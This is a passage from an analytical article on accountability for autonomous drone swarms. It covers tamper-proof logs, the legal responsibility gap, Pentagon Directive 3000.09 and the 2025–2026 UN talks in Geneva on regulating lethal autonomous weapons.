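Oktenli wants swarms to keep records that nobody can alter afterwards. The records should show when the sensors disagreed, what probability the software assigned to an identification, what that figure was based on, when each step happened, and whether the software revised its assessment. This would help distinguish an operator who ignored a warning from one who never received it.

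Even a perfect record can contain false information. Oktenli imagines an enemy who slowly feeds a swarm misleading data for weeks. The drones' readings would agree with one another, and the log would look orderly. An outdated map has the same effect without any enemy action. The record might show that a building matched an entry on the target list, but not that the building had since become a school.

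Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, argues that human decisions stop being meaningful if people don't know how a machine reached its result, where its information came from or how old it was. A log can help with all three, but only if someone sees the relevant part before the attack. Afterwards, it can still help investigators.

Attack drones also raise a practical problem, because they blow up with their memory on board. Unless a drone sends its data first, a mistaken strike may destroy the best evidence about it. Sending sensor data from 100 drones would take a lot of bandwidth, and jamming could stop it.

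### Whether there is a responsibility gap

According to Oktenli's summary, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave four reasons in 2022 why accountability becomes difficult with autonomous weapons. How the law applies to these weapons is unsettled. Unpredictable software makes old disputes about blame worse. Responsibility is spread thinly across the many people who contribute, from programmers to commanders. Finally, a commander deciding to use a weapon may not be able to foresee how it will behave.

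Oktenli sees only the last as partly an engineering problem. He argues that the law still applies, because states remain responsible for wrongful acts and courts can still prosecute individuals. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do. A state can therefore owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no officer is guilty of a crime.

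Those who doubt that the gap is new can point out that mistakes by people can also cause a disaster without anyone becoming criminally liable. In October 2015 a fully crewed American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

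But the investigators at Kunduz could still identify people who had misread information or failed to follow procedures. If software does the same work, some of those human mistakes disappear. An engineer may have chosen a threshold years earlier for a different kind of road, and the commander may have relied on a test report that seemed sound. Each person could have acted reasonably, and the swarm could still have attacked the milk tanker.

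The gap is real but narrower than the phrase suggests. It is widest for criminal punishment of individuals and much smaller for the responsibility of states. It also shrinks when people knew about a weakness in advance. A commander who has read that the software confuses milk tankers with military ones, and uses it anyway on a road to a dairy, can't credibly blame the machine. Better testing and clear approval records can therefore reduce the gap without a new treaty, but they depend on armed forces' willingness to investigate themselves.

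### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every attack, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive autonomous systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the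 review in cases of urgent military need.

If a swarm's operator picks out a convoy of 100 trucks and software decides which drone attacks which truck, the swarm may count as semi-autonomous. If the operator orders it to find and destroy any enemy supply truck in a district, it is autonomous. A loose reading of the phrase "specific target groups" could exempt a very capable swarm from the senior review.

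Other requirements in the directive affect how long an order lasts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft loses communications, it must not choose targets that no operator has selected. It is apparently allowed to keep attacking targets already selected, as Auterion's drones reportedly do. The directive is a policy, not a treaty, so the Pentagon can change it without the agreement of Congress or other countries.

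### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. These include a description of the weapons, limits on those that can't comply with the law, and a requirement for human control and judgment.

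Russia opposes new rules, arguing that existing law already applies in full. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for extra prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form. At the experts' closing session, also transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye argued that the wording on control and human judgment creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

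The case has some merit, because the law already demands what the experts' earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, contained: a ban on attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and a requirement that users respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. But general duties leave difficult choices to each government. Austria, speaking at the same meeting as Russia, warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Two countries could both endorse human control while one requires approval of every aimpoint and the other allows a single order to last all night.

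Another dispute is whether human control is an existing duty or a new one. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January the chair moved human control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on new duties for these weapons. If the duty is new, countries that don't join an agreement could claim that it doesn't bind them.

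In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that directly target people and restricting others to objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a house that soldiers are using would not, because only its use makes it a military objective. Under such a rule, a swarm whose software chose its targets could search for missile launchers, but it could not search for people with rifles, as the swarms did in Burdick's Nigerian scenario. The rule would reduce the number of very difficult judgments, but it would also prevent some lawful attacks. The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

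The September text was weaker than many governments had hoped. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), pressure from Russia, the United States and others led to the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability matters for swarms because it would let investigators reconstruct an attack. But the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

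The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes.

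The conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. This mandate goes beyond further discussion but does not authorize treaty negotiations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

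Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". However, such resolutions are not binding.

Even a binding agreement might leave much about swarms unsettled unless negotiators address them explicitly. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that swarming raises distinct legal and technical concerns and that definitions should single it out. A rule written for one weapon selecting one target could leave open how many aimpoints an order may cover, or whether drones running the same software count as separate checks.

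Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that countries should consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which allowed them to adopt stricter rules without unanimous consent. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and all three are developing drone swarms.
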